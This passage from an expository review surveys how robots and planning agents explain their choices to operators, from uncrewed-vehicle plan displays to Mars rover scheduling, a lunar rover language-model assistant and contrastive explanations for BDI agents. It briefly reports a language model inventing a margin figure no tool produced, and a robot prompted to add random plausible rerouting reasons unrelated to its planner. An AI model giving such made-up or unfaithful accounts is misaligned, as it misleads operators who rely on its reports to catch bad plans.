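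In a second example, the user asks why the robot did not visit a valuable square, but the battery is too small for the trip. The program cuts the drawn path short where the battery limit ends the search, then compares what remains with the policy. The user can then learn both that the square was out of reach and that the policy was more likely to find the target.

Kraske and colleagues wrote the example explanations themselves and have not tested them with users. They designed the method to answer questions after a search. But the averages depend only on the information the robot had at the start, so a rescuer could draw a path and see the comparison before launch, in time to change the search.

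## Several uncrewed vehicles: choosing between two mission plans

An operator who supervises aircraft, ground vehicles and boats at once has little chance to plan each route by hand. In a series of experiments, most of which used military tasks, a program called an agent proposed two plans for each mission, A and B, and recommended A. The operator chose one before any vehicle moved. Plan B was already on the screen as the foil, so the operator didn't have to name one.

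Several of these experiments counted correct acceptances and correct rejections separately, so they can show whether information about a plan helps people reject a bad one or only makes them more likely to accept any plan.

### Three levels of information

Most of the experiments build on the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Jessie Chen and colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory proposed in 2014. It sorts the information a display can give about an agent into three levels, which correspond to the three levels of situation awareness. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) reviews the model and the first five studies that compared different amounts of this information. The examples in this table follow one of those studies, in which vehicles called Hawk and Panther search for a man near a military base.

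| Level | What the operator learns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent's goal and proposed actions | Plan A sends Hawk and Panther to search. |
| 2 | Its reasons | Hawk is the fastest aircraft, and Panther can avoid pedestrians. |
| 3 | The outcomes it predicts, and how uncertain they are | Hawk should arrive first. The length of the search is uncertain, and the plan assumes a short one. |

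Experiments usually add the levels cumulatively. Some add predictions and uncertainty together, while others add them separately, so two results about "Level 3" may concern different information.

Level 2 information is not always contrastive. By Lipton's standard, Hawk's speed explains why the agent recommends Plan A rather than Plan B only if Plan B uses a slower aircraft. If both plans use Hawk, the reason is still true but does not help the operator choose between them. The display in the Hawk and Panther study listed points about each plan, so the operator had to work out how the plans differed.

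Chen and colleagues suggested that an operator in an urgent situation might need only the proposed action and its predicted outcome, rather than all three levels. Bhaskara notes that nobody had tested this suggestion.

### Why one accuracy score is not enough

An overall score can rise just because people agree more often, as in the *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* experiment. Agreeing more often can also do harm. Suppose a new display leads people to accept 90% of an agent's recommendations instead of 70%, and they accept good and bad ones equally often. This table shows how often they would end up with the better plan in this hypothetical case.

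| Recommendations that are right | Old display (people accept 70%) | New display (people accept 90%) |
|---|---|---|
| 8 in 10 | 62% | 74% |
| 5 in 10 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 in 10 | 38% | 26% |

In the first row, people with the old display accept 5.6 of the eight good recommendations and reject 0.6 of the two bad ones, for a total of 6.2 good choices out of ten. In an experiment with this agent, the new display would raise the share of good choices by 12 percentage points. If the agent's data later became so poor that the agent was usually wrong, the same display would lower that share by 12 points. The separate rates show the problem immediately, because the new display raises correct acceptance from 70% to 90% but lowers correct rejection from 30% to 10%.

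Researchers often combine the two rates into a measure of how well people tell good advice from bad, called sensitivity:

d′ = z(share of good advice accepted) − z(share of bad advice accepted)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve. In the example, sensitivity is zero with both displays because people accept good and bad advice at the same rate. A separate measure, bias, captures how inclined they are to agree in general.

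### An experiment in which people caught more bad plans

In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management*, Mercado, Rupp and colleagues (2016) gave each participant 24 missions, eight at each of three levels of information. The agent recommended the wrong plan in three of every eight missions because of outside information, such as the commander's intent or new intelligence. Before each mission, participants received four messages, two of which were relevant to the choice.

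The simplest display showed only the plans. The next added the agent's reasons, in a text box and a wheel-shaped diagram whose wedges stood for factors such as speed and coverage. The fullest display also showed what the agent was unsure about, such as how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. The first two rows of this table come from the rates and gains in Bhaskara's review. The third row combines them in a ratio of five good recommendations to three bad ones.

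| | Plans only | With reasons | With reasons and uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct acceptance | 76% | 87% | 89% |
| Correct rejection | 55% | 67% | 81% |
| Better plan chosen, all missions | 68% | 80% | 86% |

Both rates rose, so people were not just agreeing more. Sensitivity calculated from these averages rises from about 0.8 to 1.6 and then 2.1. The reasons helped with both good and bad recommendations, while the uncertainty information helped almost only with bad ones.

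Response time and workload did not change significantly. People trusted the agent's recommendations more with the fullest display than with the simplest. Their trust in the agent's analysis of information stayed the same, which was reasonable because the supporting information was accurate throughout.

The displays probably succeeded partly because they showed people where to look. Someone who has just read a message from the commander can check whether the agent's reasons take it into account, and a note that the effect of fog is uncertain points them to one thing to examine. The high error rate may also have kept people alert. The rejection rates are fairly rough, though, because each participant saw only three bad recommendations per display.

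### Later experiments and bad advice

A follow-up study gave all participants the agent's reasons and tested the effect of adding predictions and uncertainty. According to Barnes, Chen and Hill (2017), in *Humans and Autonomy*, people made the best choices when the display included uncertainty, and the improvement was clearest in correct rejections. Trust did not rise significantly. Stowers, Kasdaglis and colleagues (2017), in *Insights Into Human-Agent Teaming*, warn that showing uncertainty may reduce trust and make a system seem less usable. If showing uncertainty helps people refuse bad plans, though, those effects would be a poor reason to leave it out.

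Stowers, Barnes and colleagues (2020), in *The IMPACT of Agent Transparency on Human Performance*, also compared three levels of information in a base-defence task. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* lists this experiment among those in which more information led to more accurate choices without slowing people down or adding to their workload. But it also cites a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues in which people with more information rejected less of the bad advice, became more biased towards agreeing and were worse at telling good advice from bad.

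The results of two later experiments fall in between. In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability*, with about 190 participants, people accepted 94% of the good advice with a high level of information and 88% with a medium level. The rate at which they correctly rejected bad advice did not differ significantly between the two levels. The 2024 experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* had the same pattern. This table shows the effects of the fuller display compared with the simplest one in each experiment.

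| Experiment | Correct acceptance | Correct rejection | Response time | Workload | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mercado and colleagues | higher | higher | same | same | higher |
| *Transparent Automated Advice* | higher | same | shorter | lower | higher |
| *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* | higher | same | shorter | lower | higher |

The unchanged rejection rate in the 2024 experiment is surprising because the fuller display contained the evidence of each mistake. The 131 students each chose vehicles for 200 missions, with up to 25 seconds per choice. They had to weigh travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover the vehicle, and adjust these figures for conditions such as rain along the route. The decision aid recommended the wrong vehicle in a quarter of the missions because it had either missed one of these conditions or miscalculated its effect.

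With the fuller display, bar charts showed each adjustment the aid had made. If the aid had missed the rain, the rain symbol appeared on the map but not on the chart, so a student who compared the two could find the mistake. The student then had to work out whether correcting it would change the ranking of the two vehicles, because the aid also made harmless mistakes in a tenth of the missions where its advice was right.

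The students may not have checked the advice closely. The charts showed results that the students would otherwise have had to calculate, which would explain why they decided faster and reported less workload. But doing the calculations is also a way of checking the advice, so people may lose that check when a display gives them the results.

In *Transparent Automated Advice*, people with the fuller display rejected a smaller share of the bad advice when the aid was more reliable. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir (2022), in *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance*, call the general problem the automation conundrum: the better automation works, the less likely its supervisor is to notice when it fails.

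### Confidence, dates and other additions

About half of the students in the 2024 experiment also saw a confidence rating for each of the aid's recommendations. The researchers told them that "highly confident" meant 90% and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The ratings had no overall effect on any of the outcomes. Students rejected more advice when it was rated "somewhat confident", but they rejected more of both the good and the bad advice.

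The label was of limited help because, with only two plans, a recommendation that is right 60% of the time is still better than a guess. Someone who cannot judge the plans should accept it, so a "somewhat confident" label is useful only if it prompts a better check. The paper contrasts this with an earlier study of pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft, in which low-confidence advice was right only 25% of the time, so the pilots could improve their decisions just by rejecting it.

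Mercado and colleagues' notes about uncertainty were more specific. An operator who reads "The effect of fog on speed is uncertain" knows to check the fog, whereas one who reads "somewhat confident" has to check everything. The experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that this explains their different results, but a new experiment could easily compare the two kinds of message.

Even specific detail can make an explanation less effective. In a study that Bhaskara reviews, an agent recommended route changes for a convoy of crewed and uncrewed vehicles. People accepted fewer recommendations that they should have rejected when the agent gave a reason, such as dense fog in the area. This improvement disappeared when the message also gave the age of the fog report. The researchers thought the extra detail had made the message ambiguous.

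This is a warning for the supply-drone example, where dating the risk estimate would have helped the operator spot outdated information. An operator who reads that a report is an hour old also needs to know whether fog there usually lasts an hour. "This report is an hour old, and fog here usually clears within 30 minutes" would be easier to use than the age alone.

In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues tested supporting information with and without a recommendation. They expected the information to be most useful to people who received no recommendation and had to choose for themselves. But it improved decisions only when a recommendation came with it, even though people without one seemed to examine the information more carefully. A recommendation may help by giving people a specific claim to test, whereas people without one have to solve the whole problem.

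### Explaining before and after the mission

Christopher Miller, a human factors researcher (not the Miller who surveyed the social science of explanation), objects to giving operators so much information during a task. People hand work to automation to save attention. An operator who studies the agent's reasons, predictions and uncertainties uses up that attention, and one who had to take in all the agent's information would save none.

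If six vehicles each need a decision every two minutes and the operator spends 15 seconds reading each explanation, reading alone takes up 90 of every 120 seconds.

Miller proposes moving much of the explanation to planning and debriefing. Before a mission, the operator and the system can go through the goals, the priorities and the likely responses to trouble without time pressure. Afterwards, the operator can learn why the system did something unexpected, and so will know what to expect next time. Short messages may then be enough during the mission, because the operator already understands the reasoning behind them. The treasure-hunt program instead interrupted players only when its advice was likely to surprise them.

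Van de Merwe and colleagues conclude that transparency can improve performance without adding to mental workload when people respond to an agent's proposals. The participants in the plan-choice experiments had to judge every plan anyway, so information that made this easier was welcome. Miller's objection about workload applies more to operators who would otherwise leave the agent alone and attend to something else. The students in the 2024 experiment had nothing else to attend to, and the researchers acknowledge that managing real vehicles involves more multitasking.

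Perelman, Wright and colleagues (2020), in *Human-Autonomy Teaming Essential Research Program Project 2*, describe two displays that the US Army developed for crews who direct robotic combat vehicles, mainly for use during planning. One draws the complete route a vehicle will take. The other, the Comparator Display, plots scores for several routes on criteria such as fuel use, radio signal and avoidance of possible roadside bombs, so a crew can see the trade-offs between routes before the vehicle sets out.

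Ten civilian employees of the Army's research laboratory tested an early version of the Comparator Display that showed one route at a time. They had to work out whether the planner had chosen the route to make movement easier, to avoid electronic threats such as jammers, to avoid bombs, or for all three reasons. Their performance improved by about 16% on average with the display. But everyone had already done the same 44 tasks without it, so some of the improvement may come from practice.

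The route display test was an even poorer measure of understanding. Participants saw the vehicle's full route and then drew the route they expected it to take, so the test mostly measured how well they could copy a line. Neither test measured whether an explanation given during planning still helps during the mission.

### When conditions change after planning

The main reply to Miller is that a mission may not go as planned, and an explanation given beforehand cannot account for information that arrives later. Mercado and colleagues' agent went wrong because it did not account for outside information of this kind, and people needed to see its current reasons to notice what was missing. A debriefing can help only with later missions.

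Agreeing before a mission on when to switch plans can shorten the explanations needed during it. For example, the operator and the system could agree that Plan B becomes better if fog delays the boat by more than ten minutes. The message "Expected fog delay: 12 minutes" would then be enough to explain a switch. This works only for changes that somebody foresaw, so a new threat in an unexpected place would need a fresh comparison of the plans.

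*Mission Management in Human Autonomy Teams* (Ernst, Thomas-Friedrich and Friedrich, 2026) describes a cockpit interface for a future in which a pilot supervises a group of drones while flying. The researchers developed it at the German Aerospace Center with several fighter pilots. A planning system proposes the missions, and the pilot monitors the current plan, chooses between alternatives and adapts them if necessary.

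In their example, eight drones are about to attack an airfield when an air-defence missile system appears near the runway. The current plan's expected success drops, and red icons mark the increased risk to the drones and the problems with their tasks. The system proposes Plans A and B. The pilot can compare both with the current plan, see on a map which drone would go to which target, and check when each task would take place.

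The interface arranges information in layers to minimise reading. The top layer shows the expected success of the whole mission. Below it are two figures, one for how well the plan meets the mission's objectives and one for risk. Icons break these down further, for example into timing, use of resources and danger to the pilot's own aircraft. The icons are grey when there is no problem, yellow for a moderate problem and red for a serious one. Details such as the state of an engine appear only if the pilot asks for them.

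This is a sensible compromise between explaining everything and explaining nothing, but the top figure can hide the choice that the pilot is supposed to make. In one of the paper's illustrations, a plan meets 60% of the objectives and has a risk of 80%, and its overall success is 40%. These numbers fit a simple average of 60% for objectives and 20% for safety (100% minus the risk). If that is the rule, a plan with 90% for objectives and 60% risk gets 65% overall, and so does a plan with 60% for objectives and 30% risk. A pilot who looks only at the top figure would think there was nothing to decide, yet Ernst and colleagues give this kind of trade-off as a reason for keeping a human in charge.

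The percentages also come without uncertainty estimates, although uncertainty information helped Mercado and colleagues' participants most with bad plans. A range such as "risk 30–60%" would take up little space and could show the pilot when the difference between two plans is too small to rely on.

Ernst and colleagues have not yet evaluated the interface with fighter pilots. Earlier studies of similar displays found that airline and drone pilots could identify abnormal system states accurately. However, it is harder to notice that a grey icon should be red than to recognise a red one. If the planning system had not detected the missiles near the runway, the risk icons would have stayed grey. The evaluation should include a mission in which the system misses a threat like this but pilots can find the information elsewhere in the cockpit, to test whether they still reject the plan.

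## Planetary rovers: explaining a schedule or a drive before it is sent

A planetary rover's team has much longer to study a plan than a pilot or a ship's officer does. Signals take roughly 4 to 24 minutes to reach Mars, according to R&D World, so the team can't steer a rover live and instead sends a plan and waits for the results. Waldram (2025) reports in *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Operations Rollout* that planning the next stretch of work for NASA's Perseverance rover takes 6.5 hours on average. That leaves the team time to ask why a plan omits something, change the plan and try again.

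A mistake can also be permanent. Astronomy's *AI pilots Perseverance across 1500 feet of martian terrain* reports that Spirit, an earlier rover, got stuck in soft sand in 2009 and never came free.

### Why the schedule left something out

Perseverance's scientists and engineers submit activities such as drives and photographs, and a program on Earth called Copilot fits them into the rover's day. *Ground and Onboard Automated Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Yelamanchili, Rabideau and colleagues, 2021) reports that the mission was using Copilot daily by March 2021. A companion tool, Crosscheck, explains why Copilot could not schedule an activity. The foil is a schedule that includes the missing activity, and nobody has to specify it because the team wants every activity it submits.

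*Using Explainable Scheduling for the Mars 2020 Rover Mission* (Agrawal, Yelamanchili and Chien, 2020) describes how Crosscheck works. Copilot places activities in order of priority and never moves one that it has placed. If an activity no longer fits anywhere, Copilot leaves it out and continues with the next. Crosscheck then looks for the higher-priority activity that took the missing activity's last possible time. It reruns Copilot with only the first half of the higher-priority activities and the missing one. If the missing activity now fits, the cause is in the second half; otherwise, it is in the first. By repeatedly halving the list, Crosscheck can search 16 activities in four reruns.

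It then searches for the smallest set of constraints that rules out the activity. Suppose the team wants a one-hour observation with an instrument on the rover's arm.

| Constraint | Times that satisfy it |
|---|---|
| Hours the team allows | 10:00–12:00 and 14:00–16:00 |
| Arm is free | 11:00–15:00 |
| No clash with radio contact | 10:00–11:00 and 12:00–14:00 |

Any two of these constraints leave at least an hour free, but no hour satisfies all three. Crosscheck tests the constraints one at a time, then in pairs, then in threes, and stops when it finds a conflict. In realistic plans, no conflict has involved more than three constraints. The team can rarely change the radio contact or the observation's need for the arm, but it can often relax the allowed hours. If the team allows the observation until 13:00, it can be scheduled from 12:00 to 13:00.

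In one of the paper's examples of a simpler failure, an activity requires the drill to be stowed but nothing earlier in the plan stows it, so the team can add an activity that does. In another, a heater would have to start outside its permitted hours, so the team has to move the activity that needs the heat.

Energy shortages usually have many causes. For any chosen time, Crosscheck lists everything that has used energy up to then, starting with whatever used the most. In the paper's example, the top two entries are heaters for the wheels and the arm. Copilot adds heating automatically, so a scientist might not have thought of the heaters.

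The list can also include an activity that did not contribute to the failure. Suppose a heater uses a lot of energy at 08:00, the rover then sleeps until its battery is full at noon, and an activity at 15:00 fails for lack of energy. The heater may top the list, but removing it would not help, because the battery was full at noon even with the heater in the schedule. Agrawal and colleagues planned to remove such entries.

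Copilot can fail to schedule an activity even when the day has room for it. Suppose activity A can take place at 10:00 or 11:00 and activity B only at 10:00. If A has priority and Copilot places it at 10:00, B fails, although both would fit with A at 11:00. Crosscheck shows that A blocked B, so the team can restrict A to 11:00. The method of Krarup and colleagues could find a schedule with both activities but could not explain how Copilot's search had missed it.

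The 2020 version of Crosscheck identified the conflict but did not yet explicitly suggest changes, so users had to work them out. Agrawal and colleagues report, without giving figures, that users in weekly test sessions could usually tell what to change from Crosscheck's notes alone. Some of the tool's terms were unfamiliar to people without a background in scheduling.

### A schedule that changes on Mars

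Perseverance has also had an onboard scheduler since October 2023. According to *Trusted AI on Mars* (Chien, 2026), it revises the schedule an average of 16 times a day, for example when an activity ends early. *Simple Planner on Mars2020 Ground Software* (Connell, Reich and colleagues, 2025) notes that the revised schedule can differ greatly from the one made on Earth.

Crosscheck therefore explains a forecast, but the team approves a set of limits, such as "start between 11:30 and 13:30" or "start after the drive". If a photograph has to show the ground before the rover drives over it, the team must require that order, even if the schedule on Earth already has it.

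At first, the mission let the onboard scheduler start activities early or late but not reorder them. It later allowed reordering and optional activities. Waldram says trust grew as operators got used to writing constraints and saw the scheduler save time and energy. More than 150 staff had also taken part in training. The rollout therefore can't show how much Crosscheck's explanations contributed to that trust.

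Engineers can also investigate a decision after the rover has made it. *Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) describes a tool that reruns the onboard scheduling code from the rover's actual starting conditions and shows each step.

### Questions about a drive on the Moon

*Large Language Model Explainability for Planning Lunar Rover Trajectories under Uncertainty* (Ho, Adang and colleagues, 2026) presents an assistant that lets scientists question a planned drive in ordinary language. The study simulates a mission based on VIPER, a NASA rover designed to look for ice near one of the Moon's poles.

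The rover has 24 hours to drill at three sites, survey at least 190 metres of ground and reach an exit point. Drilling takes 5.5 hours per site, which leaves 7.5 hours for everything else. The sun stays close to the horizon and interferes with the cameras when the rover drives directly towards or away from it, so the rover has to zigzag in those directions. The rover's speed is uncertain because of wheel slip, navigation errors and faults.

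The planner picks ten candidate drill sites from an ice map and selects the three that it expects the rover to visit fastest. It then plans the route with Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves with randomly drawn speeds and estimates how good each choice is from the results. The score for each move is

R = R_event − αΔt − βτ²

R_event is the reward for drilling, surveying or reaching the exit. Δt is the time the move takes, τ is the share of the 24 hours used by the end of it, and α and β are weights. Because τ is squared, the last penalty is four times as large for a move ending at hour 24 as for one ending at hour 12. Finally, the planner uses spare time for detours that survey more ground.

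A scientist cannot tell from these scores whether the rover is likely to finish on time, or what would be lost by visiting the sites in a different order. The assistant is a language model that answers such questions in the science team's vocabulary. It receives the question and a set of instructions, and can look up mission documents and the planner's code and results. It also has eight tools, which let it, for example, replan with a different start time, ice map or choice of sites, or simulate a plan repeatedly to estimate the risk of running late. Its instructions require it to take every fact from a tool or the user's question.

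A scientist can therefore ask for a foil, and the assistant has the planner compute it, as Krarup and colleagues did for the warehouse robots. In one test, the original plan took 20.15 hours. When the researchers imposed a different order of sites, the new plan took 24.45 hours and broke the limit. An answer based on these figures gives the scientist a reason to keep the original order.

### How often the answers were right

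Ho and colleagues wrote 115 questions that a science team might ask and ran each one four times. They tested two language models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on 5 March 2026 (Nolan, *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4, its most powerful model for enterprise work*, 2026), and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8 on 28 May 2026 (Anthropic, *Claude Opus 4.8*, 2026). This table shows how faithful GPT-5.4's answers were to the planner's results and the source documents.

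| What GPT-5.4 received | Faithfulness |
|---|---|
| The question only | 26.7% |
| The question and the instructions | 56.1% |
| The same, with planning tools | 72.6% |
| The same, with tools, documents, code and results | 90.9% |

Opus 4.8 scored the answers. The researchers also labelled 50 answers by hand, and Opus agreed with them 87.8% of the time. Its disagreement rate of about 12% is higher than the full assistant's failure rate of about 9%, so the 90.9% could easily be several points off. An error of that size would not explain the gap between 26.7% and 90.9%.

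The paper describes the 90.9% as a share of answers in one place and as a share of factual claims in another. The difference matters for long answers. If each claim independently had a 90.9% chance of being right, an answer with five claims would be entirely right only 62% of the time.

Opus 4.8 scored 65.3% as the assistant, but the judge, GPT-5.4, matched the human labels only half the time. That was no better than chance and failed the paper's own test for a reliable judge, so the scores can't show which model is more faithful. In one clear case, Opus invented a detail. When asked how much of the 24 hours was left over, it added that one stretch of the route had contributed 1.4 hours of the margin, a figure that no tool had produced. A scientist might well trust the answer more because of that figure.

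GPT-5.4's answer that the plan left 3.85 hours for surveying was correct. Someone who remembers only the number could mistake it for a reserve against delays, even though the planner may already have used much of it for detours.

The assistant answered consistently when people reworded requests for a single fact or a new plan, but less consistently when they reworded questions about how the planner worked or why the path took a certain course. Asked how the planner weighs the amount of ice against uncertainty, it sometimes gave the correct formula, a weighted sum, and sometimes said that uncertainty only breaks ties. Suppose site A scores 10 for ice and 1 for uncertainty, and site B scores 9 and 4. With equal weights, the planner chooses B by 13 to 11, because it is designed to explore uncertain places. A scientist who had been given the tie-break explanation would expect A and might think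 B was a mistake.

No science team used the assistant in the study, so whether it helps people catch a bad plan is unknown.

### A plausible reason and the real one

The lunar assistant's explanations can be faithful because it has access to the planner's own numbers. An explanation from a language model given only a picture or a path is a guess. Suppose the rover zigzags across a plain because of the low sun. A model given the path and a photograph with a few rocks might generate, "The rover is weaving between the rocks to stay safe." This fits the picture, but the planner would have chosen the same zigzag without the rocks. A scientist who believed the explanation might move the survey to smoother ground to save time, but the rover would zigzag there too.

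In *Trust Through Transparency*, Sotomi, Kodi and Arab (2025) built an explanation system of this kind for a small indoor robot. One program captions the camera image, and another marks the parts of the image that seem important. GPT-3.5 Turbo turns their output into a sentence, which it is instructed to begin with "I see" and "end with a random suitable rerouting phrase of your choice". The prompt contains neither the planner's path nor its reasons. Of the 30 people surveyed, 73.3% said the explanations helped them understand the robot's decisions, but the survey could not reveal that the planner's reasons were missing, because a suitable random phrase sounds just like a real reason.

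The robot guide dog in Young, Lian and colleagues (2026), *Navigation Explainability for Object Avoidance with LLMs for Assistive Robots*, is an intermediate case. Its language model receives the detected obstacles and, in two of the three versions tested, the planned path. When it has the path, it can correctly report that the robot is about to turn right. But if it says "Chair on left, moving right", the listener will assume that the chair is the reason, even though the robot may be turning because the corridor bends. The 12 participants, ten of them sighted people wearing eye masks, rated their trust and satisfaction. The study did not check whether the stated reasons matched how the planner chose the path.

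Developers can check such a reason by removing its supposed cause and running the planner again. If the planned route still zigzags on a map without rocks, the rocks were not the reason for the zigzags.

Another approach is to record the robot's reasons as it makes decisions. Luckcuck and colleagues, whose nuclear-store rover can "dry-run" a forbidden instruction, propose sending all the system's information through one central component, where an agent that reasons with explicit beliefs chooses among prewritten plans. Machine learning handles only narrower tasks, such as recognising objects in images. An explainer stores the agent's beliefs and the plan each one triggered, so an explanation such as "I turned back because I believed there was an obstacle" would be taken from the record instead of guessed afterwards.

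### What the robot expects to find

A robot often has to choose a route before seeing where it leads. In *Generating High-Quality Explanations for Navigation in Partially-Revealed Environments*, Stein (2021) explains such choices by stating how the robot's expectations would have to change for it to choose a different route.

Each option is a boundary between explored and unexplored space. From a camera image, a neural network estimates three things about what lies beyond: the chance P that it leads to the goal, the remaining distance if it does (R_S), and the distance wasted if it is a dead end (R_E). If D is the distance to the boundary, the expected cost is

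Q = D + P × R_S + (1 − P) × (R_E + cost of the best remaining option)

Suppose a rover can try a gap in a ridge 20 metres away or take a known route of 180 metres. If the gap leads through, the goal is 100 metres beyond it. If not, the rover wastes 60 metres, then drives 20 metres back and 180 metres along the known route. If P is the probability that the gap leads through, the expected distance for trying it is 20 + 100P + 260(1 − P), or 280 − 160P. If the rover estimates P at 70%, the expected distance is 168 metres and it tries the gap. It would take the known route if its estimate were below 62.5%. An operator who has seen rubble in the gap can judge whether 70% is too high, and knows that a small correction would change the route.

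Stein's program finds a counterfactual by adjusting the neural network in small steps until the robot would choose the user's option. It reports only the few estimates that matter most. The adjustments also change the network's other estimates, so changing only the reported ones might not change the route.

Stein tested whether the explanations could correct bad behaviour on the 50 simulated trips through university buildings where the robot had done worst compared with a simple planner. At one point in each trip, a program that knew the whole map identified the better choice, and the robot adopted the changes the explanation described. This worked on 37 trips when explanations used four estimates and on 43 when they used all of them. With four estimates, the average distance fell from 124 to 94, though the simple planner still did better, at 85.

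No people took part in the test. Stein points out that a robot trained to perform well may learn to overestimate the chance that a passage leads to the goal, so that it does not miss good routes. An estimate of "70%" would then accurately describe what drove the decision but be higher than the real chance. The explanation also doesn't show what in the image led the network to that figure.

### When the uncertainty is in the ground

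An operator can check a plan's arithmetic, its constraints and the map it used, but the ground is harder to check. Luckcuck and colleagues mention software that can prove an agent will eventually believe it has reached its destination, but such a proof does not show that the rover has arrived.

Perseverance ran into this problem in autumn 2024 on a slope called Summerland Trail, where its wheels had very little grip and many drives stopped early. *Roving on the Edge* (Maimone, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that the team had expected an easy climb because the slope was moderate and looked like ground that rovers had crossed before. At another site, Midtoya, slip exceeded 94%, meaning the rover moved less than 6 metres for every 100 metres its wheels turned. An explanation that called Summerland Trail "a moderate slope with no visible hazards" would have been faithful to the evidence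 but would not have helped the team spot the danger.

Evidence that the planner did not have can also help operators check a plan. In December 2025, Anthropic's Claude models planned two Perseverance drives from orbital images and slope data. NASA says engineers checked more than 500,000 variables in a virtual copy of the rover before sending the commands. Anthropic's *Claude AI Powers NASA's First AI-Planned Mars Rover Drive* reports that the rover's drivers also had ground photographs, which the model had not seen. These showed sand ripples beside a narrow corridor more clearly, in detail that a longer explanation based on the orbital images could not have supplied, and the drivers adjusted the route there.

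Simulations also depend on what their designers assume about the ground. In the lunar study, 99.5% of 200 simulated runs finished within 24 hours, but all of them used speeds from the same assumed range. A scientist can make a cruder check without that assumption. The plan takes 20.15 hours, with 16.5 for drilling and 3.65 for driving. If there are no detours, the rover could take about twice as long to drive and still finish within 24 hours. The scientist can then consider whether the ground could slow the rover that much.

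An explanation can give a similar threshold for slip. Suppose a direct route over a hill is 100 metres long, a route around it is 150 metres with 10% slip, and the planner minimises how far the wheels turn. On the longer route, the wheels must turn 150 ÷ 0.9, or about 167 metres. The direct route needs less than that only if its slip stays below 40%. Nobody can read the slip from a photograph, but Perseverance estimates it on almost every drive by comparing successive images, and the team can set a limit at which the rover stops. That limit must also account for the risk of the rover digging itself in, which may happen below 40% slip.

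## Software agents: does a contrast help more than a full explanation?

Many of the systems described so far compare the planner's choice with a foil, on the assumption that a comparison helps people more than a complete list of reasons. Winikoff's study *Contrastive explanations of BDI agents* tested this assumption by giving some participants contrastive explanations, some full explanations and some no explanation.

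A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a program that stores information it treats as true (its beliefs) and its goals (its desires), and commits to plans for reaching those goals (its intentions). An explanation can therefore draw on what the agent has stored, as in the design for the nuclear-store rover.

### From a tree of goals to a list of reasons

A goal-plan tree sets out every way in which an agent can reach a goal. The main goal is at the top, smaller goals branch off below it, and actions are at the ends of the branches. At some points the agent must follow every branch, and at others it chooses one. Winikoff's example is an agent that can get coffee in three ways:

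- The kitchen has poor but free coffee. The agent first needs a staff card, either its own or a colleague's.
- Ann's office has decent free coffee, but only when Ann is in.
- The shop has good coffee, which costs money.

Suppose Ann is out, both cards are available and the agent has money. The agent takes its own card and goes to the kitchen. A full explanation of why it took its own card gives six reasons, covering the goal behind the action, the conditions that made it possible, the options that were unavailable and the agent's preferences among the rest.

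A contrastive question shortens the explanation. The program finds the point in the tree where the fact and the foil diverge, and omits the reasons above it. It also omits the conditions for earlier actions, because someone who asks about this action has presumably accepted the ones before it. The last column of this table applies Winikoff's formula to a second foil, which the paper does not work through.

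| Reason for taking its own card | Full explanation | Foil: a colleague's card | Foil: going to the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wanted kitchen coffee | yes | | yes |
| A staff card was available | yes | | yes |
| It had its own card | yes | yes | yes |
| Ann was not in her office | yes | | yes |
| It prefers its own card to a colleague's | yes | yes | yes |
| It prefers kitchen coffee to shop coffee | yes | | yes |
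| Number of reasons | 6 | 2 | 6 |

Asking why the agent chose the kitchen over the shop doesn't shorten the explanation, because the two options branch at the top of the tree. The answer even includes Ann's absence and the preference between cards, neither of which helps explain that choice. If the user doesn't name a foil, the program combines the answers for every possible foil, which in this example also gives all six reasons.

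Winikoff measured how much shorter contrastive explanations usually are by generating 1,000 random trees with at least 20 nodes each and counting the reasons for every action and every valid foil. Once full explanations had more than ten reasons, the median length of the contrastive explanations stayed roughly constant as the full ones grew. Contrastive explanations were also substantially shorter for two trees from a programming competition, one for a lift controller and one for a logistics system. But the conditions in a random tree have no meaning, so the count cannot show whether the filter removed anything a person would have wanted to know.

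### A pancake robot and a rescue drone

The second part of the study was an online survey about a pancake-making robot and a search-and-rescue drone. Each participant read three short scenarios about each machine. The explanations came after the machine had acted, so participants could not approve or reject the action.

Of the 161 people who responded, Winikoff excluded 30 who failed at least one attention check and 27 whose answers to two sets of questions about trust disagreed, which left 104. The published averages imply that 34 of them read contrastive explanations and 35 read full ones, so the other 35 read none. Excluding people because of their trust ratings is risky in a study of trust, since the explanations may have affected how consistently people answered.

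At the end, all the participants saw both explanations for each scenario and chose the one they preferred.

| Action | Contrastive explanation | What the full explanation added | Preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. The robot takes ingredients from the cupboard | They were all at home | It had not collected them or everything else it needed, and wanted to do so and make pancakes | Contrastive |
| 2. The robot mixes by hand | It had no mixer | It wanted to make pancake mix and pancakes | Contrastive |
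| 3. The robot flips a pancake with a spatula | It had a spatula | The first side was ready, and it wanted to cook and make pancakes | Full |
| 4. The drone heads for a charging station | It was not at the station | Its battery was low, it had no new requests, and its goal was to support the search | Full |
| 5. The drone hands over supplies | It was with the responder and had supplies still to deliver | Its task and goal, a charged battery and no new requests | No clear preference |
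| 6. The drone heads for the depot | It was not there and had no supplies | The same as in 5, and that the supplies were still undelivered | No clear preference |

In the first two scenarios, the contrastive explanation mostly left out goals any reader would take for granted. In the third and fourth, it left out the obvious reason for acting. Winikoff suggests that the third explanation used the wrong foil. The program compared using a spatula with tossing the pancake, while readers may have wondered why the robot was flipping it at all.

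The fourth scenario is an even clearer case. The drone had agreed to guide a responder, so the natural question is why it was going to charge instead. The program used "charging the battery" as the foil and gave the explanation that the drone was not yet at the station, which is true but leaves out the low battery.

### Which explanation did better, and did either beat none?

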